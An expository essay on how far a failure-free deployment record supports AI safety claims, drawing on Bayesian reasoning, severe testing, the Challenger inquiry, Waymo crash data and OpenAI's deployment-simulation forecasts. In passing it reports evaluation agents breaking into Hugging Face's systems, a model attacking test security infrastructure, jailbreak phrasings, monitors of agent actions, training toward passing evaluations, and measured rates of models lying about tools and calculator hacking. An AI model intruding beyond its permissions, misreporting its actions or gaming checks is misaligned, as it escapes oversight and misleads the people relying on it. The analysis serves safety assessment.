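# Whether deploying an AI system provides evidence about its safety

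## What a safety claim says and what use can show

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually publish safety claims about a system at or before its release. These are statements about how often, or under what conditions, the system will cause or permit harm. Once the system is in use, a deployment record builds up. It consists of the failures people recorded, how much the system was used, and how people looked for failures. A failure is an event that should happen rarely or never if the safety claim is true. Engineers have long asked how far such a record confirms or disconfirms a safety claim, and NASA's managers and engineers gave very different answers before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The question now arises for AI models that their own developers say have dangerous abilities.

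On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also made a safety claim in the announcement, saying it believed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released the model two days later. If nobody has traced a severe harm to Astra by September 2027, what will we have learned about that claim?

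That question combines three others. The first is whether a year without severe harm makes the claim more credible, and by how much. The second is whether the release itself was evidence. On 3 September an outsider learned that OpenAI, which had seen test results that the outsider had not, was willing to go ahead, and this might be informative before anyone had used the model. The third is whether deciding to release the model should have made OpenAI more confident. The company already had its test results when it decided, so the decision gave it no new data about the model, and whether acting on a belief can ever make that belief more reasonable is a separate philosophical problem. These questions can have different answers. For example, an outsider might treat the release in September 2026 as slight evidence of safety and the following year without severe harm as almost no further evidence.

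### Five kinds of safety claim

The developer's claim determines which outcomes matter. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It distinguishes absolute claims, comparative claims, claims that hold only within stated operating limits, and claims that rest on what the system cannot do. A slightly different division, into five types, is more convenient for checking claims against use.

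A claim that states a failure rate is the easiest kind to check, at least in principle. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) frames catastrophic risk this way, requiring the estimated probability that AI systems cause a catastrophe while operating in a given setting for a given period to be below a threshold, such as 0.1%. Checking a rate means dividing the number of failures by exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. A single failure doesn't necessarily refute the claim, because any rate above zero allows some failures. Rates measured in tests need more care to compare with use. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak evaluations (jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's restrictions), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. Real attackers do not draw their prompts from that set,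 so a different refusal rate in use would not contradict the figure.

Other claims are that a behaviour never occurs, for instance that a model never breaks into systems it has no permission to touch. One recorded instance refutes such a claim, but a year without the behaviour supports it only to the extent that the model encountered situations that could prompt it. A developer can create those situations in a test, whereas in ordinary use nobody controls how often they arise, and often nobody knows how often they do. Earlier in 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built tests in which a model faced the hardest tasks from that evaluation and could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT‑5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack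 in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that these figures describe the test conditions and not normal production use.

An inability claim is the stronger claim that the system could not cause the harm even if someone tried to make it. Developers defend such claims with proxy tasks, reasoning that a model that fails these tasks, even after training aimed at them, could not carry out the harmful plan either. Getting the model to do the thing in question refutes the claim, even if no harm follows. A year of use without incident supports it only weakly, since perhaps no competent person tried. Tests can also provide weaker support than they appear to. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, recounts that Meta took its evaluations to rule out dangerous cyber capabilities in a model. Other researchers reran them with better methods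 of drawing out the model's abilities, and performance on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model lacked the dangerous capabilities, but its evaluations gave no grounds for that conclusion, and no record of use would have revealed this problem. Stein-Perlman also complains that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly do not state what test result would change their minds, which makes it just as hard to specify in advance what observation in use should change them.

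OpenAI claims that the safeguards on Astra's cyber skills are adequate, not that the model lacks dangerous skills. This is a fourth kind of safety claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest mainly on inability, and that once models crossed dangerous thresholds, developers would have to argue that the capabilities would not lead to unacceptable harm. Failed attacks support a claim that safeguards are adequate, while a successful attack counts against it even if it did no damage. A year without attacks provides almost no evidence.

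The same observation can support one safety claim and undermine another. OpenAI runs monitors on Astra that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop what looks unauthorised. Its stated goal is for future models to behave well enough that these monitors never trigger. Many correct interventions would therefore support the claim that the monitors work, but undermine any claim that the model behaves safely without them.

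Much of what developers publish about safety is comparative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, describes Astra as better aligned (more disposed to act as its developer intends) than GPT‑5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding tool, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour. Checking this in use also requires the predecessor's record on comparable work, but people tend to give a stronger model harder jobs. A comparative claim can also be true when both systems are unsafe. Lee and colleagues found that authors frequently rely on a baseline without establishing how safe it is, or how many failures would be too many.

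Each of these claims has conditions that determine which events count as failures. If a developer claims safety only for text inputs from authorised employees, harm caused by an outsider's use does not disprove the claim, though it may matter for other reasons. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control physical machines, ties each claim to a particular configuration, range of tasks and environment, and warns that even a well-supported claim can lapse when these change. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a counter-case arguing that, without controlled changes and repeated tests, evidence about one version guarantees nothing about the next, even if the two differ only slightly. Because AI models change often, a "year of use" may consist of a few months' use of each of several systems. Few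 researchers plan for this; in the review by Lee and colleagues, at most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring in operation.

### Internal, limited and general deployment

What a deployment record can show also depends on who uses the system. In internal deployment, the users are the developer's own staff, who might use it to automate machine-learning research, an example Clymer and colleagues give. In limited deployment, a restricted group outside the developer also gets access. OpenAI, for example, planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. In general deployment, the system is open to the public.

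Developers can usually monitor internal use most closely. OpenAI says it monitors everything that Astra and similar models do in its own work, including their written reasoning. Internal use is therefore a reasonable way to learn whether a model takes unauthorised actions, but it reveals little about misuse, since employees have little reason to attack anyone with the model. A limited group of users may bring outside skill, but the developer chose them, presumably partly to keep hostile users out.

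When a system is released to the public, it receives many more inputs, and some users deliberately try to make it misbehave. Clymer and colleagues give two reasons why a system that behaved well in evaluation may not continue to do so under these conditions. Users collectively may put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did. Some inputs that cause catastrophic misbehaviour may also be too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to appear in deployment. A failure-free record from internal use therefore leaves the claim about general deployment largely untested.

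The boundary between testing and deployment is unclear. Clymer and colleagues count testing as internal deployment when a developer moves a system to a less secure environment than before. In the Hugging Face incident, agents intruded on a third party while they were being evaluated, not used for real work.

### How far a quiet year should move a belief

The Bayes factor measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the evidence by this factor gives the odds afterwards:

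odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that a system is safe. She thinks a safe system would get through a year without a failure with probability 0.99. She thinks an unsafe one would do so with probability 0.90, because the failures in question are rare or need an unusual trigger. The Bayes factor of a failure-free year is then 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Such a year raises her odds that the system is safe from 2.33:1 to 2.57:1, which raises her probability by two percentage points, to 0.72.

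A failure in the same year would have had probability 0.01 if the system were safe and 0.10 if it were unsafe. The factor is 0.1, so her probability that the system is safe would have fallen from 0.7 to about 0.19. The asymmetry between this large fall and the small rise after a year without failure is not a bias, because the rise was much more likely. Before the year began, she gave a failure an overall chance of only 3.7%, so the possible rise and fall cancel on average.

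The result depends almost entirely on the 0.90, the chance that an unsafe system would have a failure-free record. If that chance were only 0.10, because the year was full of attacks and people watched closely, the same record would have a factor of 9.9 and would raise her probability from 0.7 to 0.96. Estimating that chance requires judging how hard the year was and how well people looked for failures, which a count of failures doesn't show.

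The physicist Richard Feynman saw this point neglected when he served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that NASA's reviews often accepted a risk on the grounds that earlier flights had run it without failure. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The probability of surviving the first shot is 5/6 if one of the gun's six chambers is loaded and 1 if the gun is empty, so survival favours "empty" by a factor of only 1.2.

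His other objection was that hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, on flights that ended safely. Officials cited a safety factor of three, because the erosion reached only a third of the seal's radius and a seal in an experiment had failed only when cut to a full radius. Feynman replied that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion was a warning. In Bayesian terms, the evidence was "no loss, with eroded seals", which is more probable for an unsafe shuttle than for a safe one. A year without disaster but with a series of near misses can have a Bayes factor below 1, in which case it should lower confidence in safety.

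### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives much the same warning without assigning a probability to the claim itself. In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) define a claim as passing a severe test if the data agree with it and if, were the claim false, the test would very probably have produced data that agree with it less well. In their informal example, a student's very high score on a challenging exam is good evidence that she has mastered the material, because it would be extraordinary for someone who had not mastered it to do so well. Severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Mayo (2004) gives the version that applies most directly to a deployment record, which is that failure to detect an error indicates its absence only if the error, had it existed,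 would very probably have been detected.

The failure-free year in the example agrees with the safety claim but is far from a severe test. An unsafe system would have had only a 0.10 probability of failing during that year, compared with 0.90 in the harder year. Both accounts therefore depend on the probability that an unsafe system would have got through the year without failing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, would require more than a hard year. They criticise AI safety cases in which a system is judged safe because its developer cannot find problems with it at deployment. They point out that aircraft are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests without a crash are one step in a longer argument.

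Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, argues that a Bayes factor may indicate strong evidence for a claim that has not been severely tested, meaning that little has been done to find its flaws. One reason is that the factor compares the claim with a rival, which may be weak. A single white swan yields an infinite factor for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", yet leaves almost every other percentage possible. Similarly, a developer who compares "safe" with "would have caused a disaster within a week" will get a large factor from a month without a disaster, but the comparison leaves out the possibility of a disaster every five years. The observer in the example avoids this problem only if her 0.90 averages over all the ways of being unsafe that she takes seriously.

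Mayo's other reason is selection. For the same data, the Bayes factor is the same whether someone chose the hypothesis and the stopping point beforehand or after looking at the results. Mayo objects that such choices can make a favourable result likely even when the claim is false. Feynman describes something similar in the certification of the space shuttle's engines. Under the aviation regulator's convention, a cracked turbine blade was a failure. When cracks appeared, NASA came to count only a completely fractured blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had yet failed. A Bayesian can account for this by treating the change of definition as part of the evidence, provided that someone recorded the old definition.

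## How much a failure-free record proves

When a safety claim states a failure rate, a short calculation gives the amount of failure-free use needed to support it. The calculation assumes that every use has the same chance of failure and that no use affects another. Even under these favourable assumptions, supporting a very low rate requires more use than a developer can usually arrange before release.

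### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use. The chance that it gets through n independent uses without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

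p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n uses without failure is about 3/n. After 3,000 such uses, the bound is about one in 1,000. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean record this long would have had less than a 5% chance. In Mayo's terms, the claim that the rate is below 3/n has passed a fairly severe test, but this does not make the claim 95% probable.

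*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no worse than the average driver. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

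Even a car twice as safe as the average driver would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the car must cover about 435 million miles to meet the same standard. Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

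Claims about more common events take much less driving to support. Drivers reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support the corresponding claim about injuries. A record can therefore be long enough to settle whether a system causes minor harm but too short to show much about whether it kills people.

### Predicting the next stretch of use

The rule of three puts a bound on a rate, but someone deciding whether to keep using a system may want to know the chance that it gets through the next month. A Bayesian can calculate this from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before seeing the record. A uniform prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and is a common way to represent ignorance. After n uses without failure, the chance of m more is then

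∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 1,000 uses without failure, the chance of another 100 is 91%. The chance of another 1,000 is only about 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. A clean record thus supports short forecasts much better than long ones, which is why Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, base the gradual growth of a fleet on forecasts over a limited horizon.

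The uniform prior is a strange way to represent beliefs about a car, since it implies a 50% chance of a fatal crash in the first mile. It still requires almost the same number of miles as the rule of three. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that the two methods differ by exactly one mile for a given bound.

### Why operation alone cannot show very low rates

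Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used a version of the prediction formula for systems that run continuously. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure has a probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failure. They were considering requirements such as the limit for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But the observer can give a system an even chance of running for another billion hours without failure only after watching it run for a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

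Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence could close the gap, such as the development method's success on earlier projects. If all ten of a company's previous systems met the standard, the uniform prior still leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh will not. The company would also have to show that the eleventh system resembles the others in the ways that matter, and engineers have no good way to measure how similar software systems are.

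Another approach is to run the system, fix each fault that appears and continue. The returns diminish because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In the tests of one command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix may also introduce a new fault, and nobody can say in advance how serious it might be. The only remedy Littlewood and Strigini saw was to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure, which brings back the original problem.

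In "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993), Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers who had built an extremely reliable system would not know it until the system had been used a great deal. Better statistics would not help, because the problem is a lack of evidence. Suppose an assessor can test a system for only a thousand hours, and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. She must in effect already believe this before the test starts.

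Regulators have dealt with this in different ways. Bishop and colleagues report that Western aviation authorities keep the one-in-a-billion standard but, for design faults, accept proof that the developer followed good practice instead of statistics. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidance that did not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems.

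### Conservative Bayesian inference

In the December 2025 mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who worked on the study by Zhao and colleagues objects to the RAND calculation because car makers do not start from ignorance. He argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking abundant precautions that give some confidence in it before it drives anywhere. He thinks the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

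A Bayesian calculation normally requires a complete prior. An engineer may have good grounds for 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some level, but no grounds for choosing among the prior distributions that fit that belief. When there are few or no failures, this choice can determine the answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the part of the prior that she can justify, then considers every prior consistent with it and uses the one that gives the safety claim the least support.

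Zhao and colleagues work this out for an assessor who has confidence θ that a car meets an engineering goal, a death rate of ε per mile. She wants to claim that the rate is below a less demanding target, p. If no deaths have occurred, the worst prior places probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. This is the worst case because a car only slightly worse than the target is the unsafe car most likely to get through the test. After n miles without a death, her confidence in the claim is at least

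θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In the paper's main example, the target is the average American driver's death rate, and the goal is a rate a hundred times lower. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it meets the target, a quarter of the RAND figure. If she starts with 10% confidence, she needs 476 million miles.

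Driving 69 million miles without a death is only weak evidence of safety. A car slightly worse than the average driver would have a 47% chance of doing it, and a car a hundred times safer would have a 99% chance. The Bayes factor is therefore 2.1, enough to raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1. The assessor in this case needs only 69 million miles because she started at 9:1. By the same formula, an assessor who started at 50% would need 273 million miles to reach 19:1, almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock require.

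Her 90% would therefore need solid support. Zhao and colleagues suggest backing up the car's machine-learning software with simpler safety subsystems, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. If these subsystems do not use machine learning, engineers can verify them by established methods. The starting confidence would then come from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of dangerous faults in long use. Failure-free simulation could add to it. Bishop and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, doubt that safety monitors can provide that support. Some hazards are hard to detect or resolve, and one cannot estimate how well a monitor will work without considering the particular car it monitors. Zhao and colleagues say that how to justify a strong enough starting confidence still needs investigation.

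The method also requires much more driving after a failure. After one death, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. However long the car drives without a death, she can never claim a death rate below the engineering goal, because her stated beliefs give no grounds for expecting one.

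### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has the best record of this kind so far. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
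|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large. At 170 million miles, Waymo had reported reductions of 92%, 83% and 82%. The figures have therefore stayed fairly stable, although the later total includes the earlier miles.

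The crash rates in the table are hard to compare fairly because operators of driverless cars must report even minor crashes to the federal road safety regulator, whereas many human drivers never tell the police about theirs. Waymo takes the human figures from police records of passenger vehicles, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. For injury crashes it also adjusts the human rate upwards, because an estimated 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The other two comparisons use no such adjustment, which probably understates Waymo's advantage.

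Some uncertainty remains. Waymo does the comparison itself, though it publishes the crash reports' ID numbers so that others can repeat it. It counts a crash as serious only if it has a police report confirming the severity. The count is only about three, so a few missing reports would noticeably change the result, but even twice as many serious crashes would leave a reduction of about 90%. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car allegedly contributed, because the police data on human drivers exclude such vehicles too.

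The record is much less informative about deaths, which the comparison groups with serious injuries. If there had been no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. That is roughly the national average in 2013, so even a perfect record would only just support the claim that the cars are no deadlier than the average driver. The national average is also an imperfect standard for Waymo, since it includes freeways, rural roads, motorcycles and large trucks. The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but only if the worst crashes are as rare relative to ordinary ones for Waymo as they are for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock gave one reason they might not be, which is that driverless cars could bring new kinds of crash, for example through cyberattacks.

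*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* complains that people still claim great safety on "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence". That would be an unfair criticism of Waymo's claims about injuries, but a fair criticism of a precise claim about deaths. Kalra and Paddock's central point, that developers could not drive such distances before releasing their cars, also still holds, since Waymo accumulated its miles by operating a taxi service. Waymo had to use other evidence to decide whether to start that service. It calls the record "retrospective validation" and explains that it uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready.

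### When uses are not independent or alike

All these calculations treat each mile or use as an independent draw from the same distribution. Suppose instead that a system's failures depend on a condition that persists for a month at a time. A language model might resist misuse until someone publishes a working jailbreak, then fail thousands of times in a few days. If the model holds a million conversations a month for a year without failing, the rule of three applied to all 12 million conversations gives an upper bound of one failure in 4 million. But if only the months are independent, there are just 12 observations, and the 95% upper bound on the chance of a month with failures is 22%.

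*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a conservative assessor who is not certain that uses are independent. Her confidence in the system rises at first as the failure-free record grows, but later it falls, and it approaches zero if the record continues indefinitely. It falls because a very long run without failure also fits well with the system being unreliable but having met a long stretch of easy conditions. Since conservative inference assumes the least favourable prior that she cannot rule out, this explanation eventually dominates. The fall is a worst case, and it takes longer to appear when she has stronger grounds for assuming independence. She cannot remove the problem by collecting more data from the same kind of use.

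Their main subject is how much detail operators record about failures. They consider a safety monitor in a car that can fail in two ways, by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger. As long as the monitor has not failed, assessors need the same number of correct decisions whether or not the log would record the type of failure. But in one example, after a single failure, an assessor who knows its type needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain her confidence, around a thousand times as many as one who knows only that a failure occurred. If she had also allowed that a good monitor might almost never fail in that particular way, no number of further correct decisions would restore her confidence. An assessor with the less detailed log may think she is being cautious when she is being too optimistic. Failures that are never logged are a separate problem.

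On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's advantage over them also varies by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A change in where the cars drive, or in the traffic around them, could therefore change the overall figure even if the cars stayed the same.

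When conditions change, assessors often count all the old evidence or none of it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose counting part of it. In their example, a driverless car has operated in a city in autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the new seasons are no more dangerous than the old ones. At that level of confidence, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios from the old seasons count for about as much as 120 from the new ones. If the car has completed 200 new scenarios, adding the 1,000 old ones raises from 84% to 90% her confidence that it fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. Further driving in autumn and winter adds less and less, because it can't show whether spring and summer are more dangerous.

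These authors assume the car doesn't change and leave software updates for later work. Zhao and colleagues had already applied a similar analysis to a new version of the software. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the assessor in their main example to accept it. If she is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it must drive about 19 million miles without a death before she accepts it too. If she is 80% confident, it must drive about 170 million, far more than the old version needed, because her strong prior confidence was in the old version and she knows the new one only by comparison. Past a certain point, additional miles without a death on the old version even increase the requirement, because they make it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is worse.

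A steady trend of improvement does not solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues discuss the falling rate at which safety drivers take over from self-driving test cars, which some researchers extrapolate to predict the next version's performance. The latest update may break the trend, and researchers will not see this from the extrapolation until failures start to occur. The rate is also a poor measure of safety, because safety drivers intervene when there is no danger and sometimes miss real danger.

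### Language models

Waymo's total probably also combines many software versions, since developers usually update driverless cars as they test them. The problem is more serious for language models, because a new version can have new abilities and attract new kinds of use. Astra's better result in OpenAI's coding simulation might make an assessor more confident that Astra is no worse than its predecessor on ordinary coding tasks. It gives her much less reason to think Astra is no worse when attackers use it, since they may be able to do more with a stronger model. If updates are frequent, each version's record may be too short to support much, and only part of it applies to the next version.

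If a harm occurs independently across conversations and people can recognise it, 3 million conversations without it are enough to bound its rate at about one in a million. A popular model can reach that number quickly. For the worst harms, such as severe cyberattacks, the evidence depends on how many serious attempts capable people have made, and ordinary requests don't add to it, however many there are.

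Catastrophic risk is even harder to bound from a failure-free record, because the relevant unit may be a whole period of deployment. A developer would need about 3,000 comparable periods without a catastrophe to support Clymer and colleagues' example threshold of 0.1% with 95% confidence from the record alone. If Astra's first year is treated as a single trial and passes without severe harm, the same method gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance of severe harm in a year. A uniform prior gives a two-thirds probability that the next year will also pass without severe harm. Hardly anyone would take these numbers as serious estimates of the danger, but only because people also draw on other knowledge.

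Confidence in such a claim has to come mainly from evidence gathered before release, as with the car a hundred times safer than the average driver. The closest equivalent of a car's emergency stop may be a simple restriction outside the model, such as a limit on which computers an agent can reach. Engineers can test such a restriction by conventional methods, but they cannot yet test the model's dispositions that way. How much the restriction protects still depends on what the particular model can do to get around it, just as the value of a safety monitor depends on the car.

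## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

If confidence that a system will not cause a catastrophe has to come mainly from evidence gathered before release, it matters how well that evidence predicts what happens in use. For failures that are common enough to count, developers can check this by forecasting before release how often the model will misbehave in a particular way, then measuring how often it does after release.

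Passing a set of tests is a weaker achievement than making a correct forecast. The blogger nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of Claude 4 during training and used the results to guide the training. Anthropic seemed to have an unstated rule to keep training until the model passed enough of the evaluations. Any model released under such a rule will have passed most of them, so an unsafe model could pass too. A developer cannot train a model this way against conversations that have not yet taken place.

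The forecast also needs to be a number. Suppose a developer forecasts 10 failures per 100,000 replies and then examines 700,000 replies. If the forecast is right, the count will very probably lie between 50 and 90. If the true rate is twice as high, the expected count is 140, and a count below 90 would be extremely unlikely. The forecast would therefore pass a severe test if the count were 70, whereas a claim that failures will be "rare" would be consistent with either 70 or 140. A correct forecast supports the rate and the method used to predict it, but someone still has to judge whether that rate is acceptable.

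### Three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from a test

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three conditions for this kind of inference. The sample must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. The test inputs must represent those the system will receive in use. Good performance must also generalise beyond the test prompts, so that passing reflects a lasting property of the model and not just an ability to pass that test.

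The rarer the harm, the larger the sample testers need. Kaur considers how well a result of no harmful replies on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, distinguishes a model with a given harm rate from one with half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to produce this result. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. For a tenfold difference in likelihood when the higher rate is one in 10,000, testers would need about 46,000 independent prompts. Many test prompts are variations on a few templates, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts.

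Testing by skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence of safety than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would be as much evidence of safety as a clean result on roughly 4,400 prompts at the 0.1% rate. A campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate.

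The second condition is harder to meet with a list of prompts written for testing. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of text similarity, the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so this does not show that the tests misrepresent real attacks. But a test that finds no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test inputs to the inputs in use, because inputs that cause failures could be rare in the test and common in use.

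Kaur notes that attackers have got past models' refusals by putting a request in the past tense, in another language, in code or in a role-play. A model may have learned to refuse certain phrasings without learning to avoid the harm.

A forecast also has to count the same thing that people will later count in use. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the total number of bad responses, so nobody can work out the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

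### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI has tried to meet the second condition by testing new models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, cut each one off just after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply.

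An automated audit then searches the new replies for previously unseen kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers add these to a list of known kinds and finalise the instructions for an AI grader that decides whether a reply is an example of each. The forecast is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags. After release, the researchers run the same grader on a sample of the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

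The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases: GPT‑5, GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4. All were "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. The researchers forecast rates for the last three releases in 20 categories, which included forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material, and misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results. They made the GPT‑5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, but produced the others retrospectively, by applying the method to models already in use.

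They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which cover nine of the categories and consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

### Mixed results

Predicted and measured rates were strongly correlated across the 60 forecasts (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's public summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish common from rare misbehaviour, but the correlation partly reflects the large differences between categories. A developer deciding whether to release a model also wants to know whether each rate will rise or fall.

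The simulation usually predicted the direction of change correctly when the change was large. In 13 cases where the older tests were also available, the measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these and the older tests in 7. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where they recorded no unsafe replies from any of the models and so could not show a change. Four of the 13 cases involve GPT‑5.4, too few to show much by themselves. The simulation was right in all four and the older tests in two.

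The assumption of no change was harder to beat. Williams and colleagues scored each GPT‑5.4 forecast by the probability it had assigned to the counts they later observed. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the study gives no evidence that the simulation was the better method overall (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts.

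| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT‑5.2, measured | GPT‑5.4, forecast | GPT‑5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

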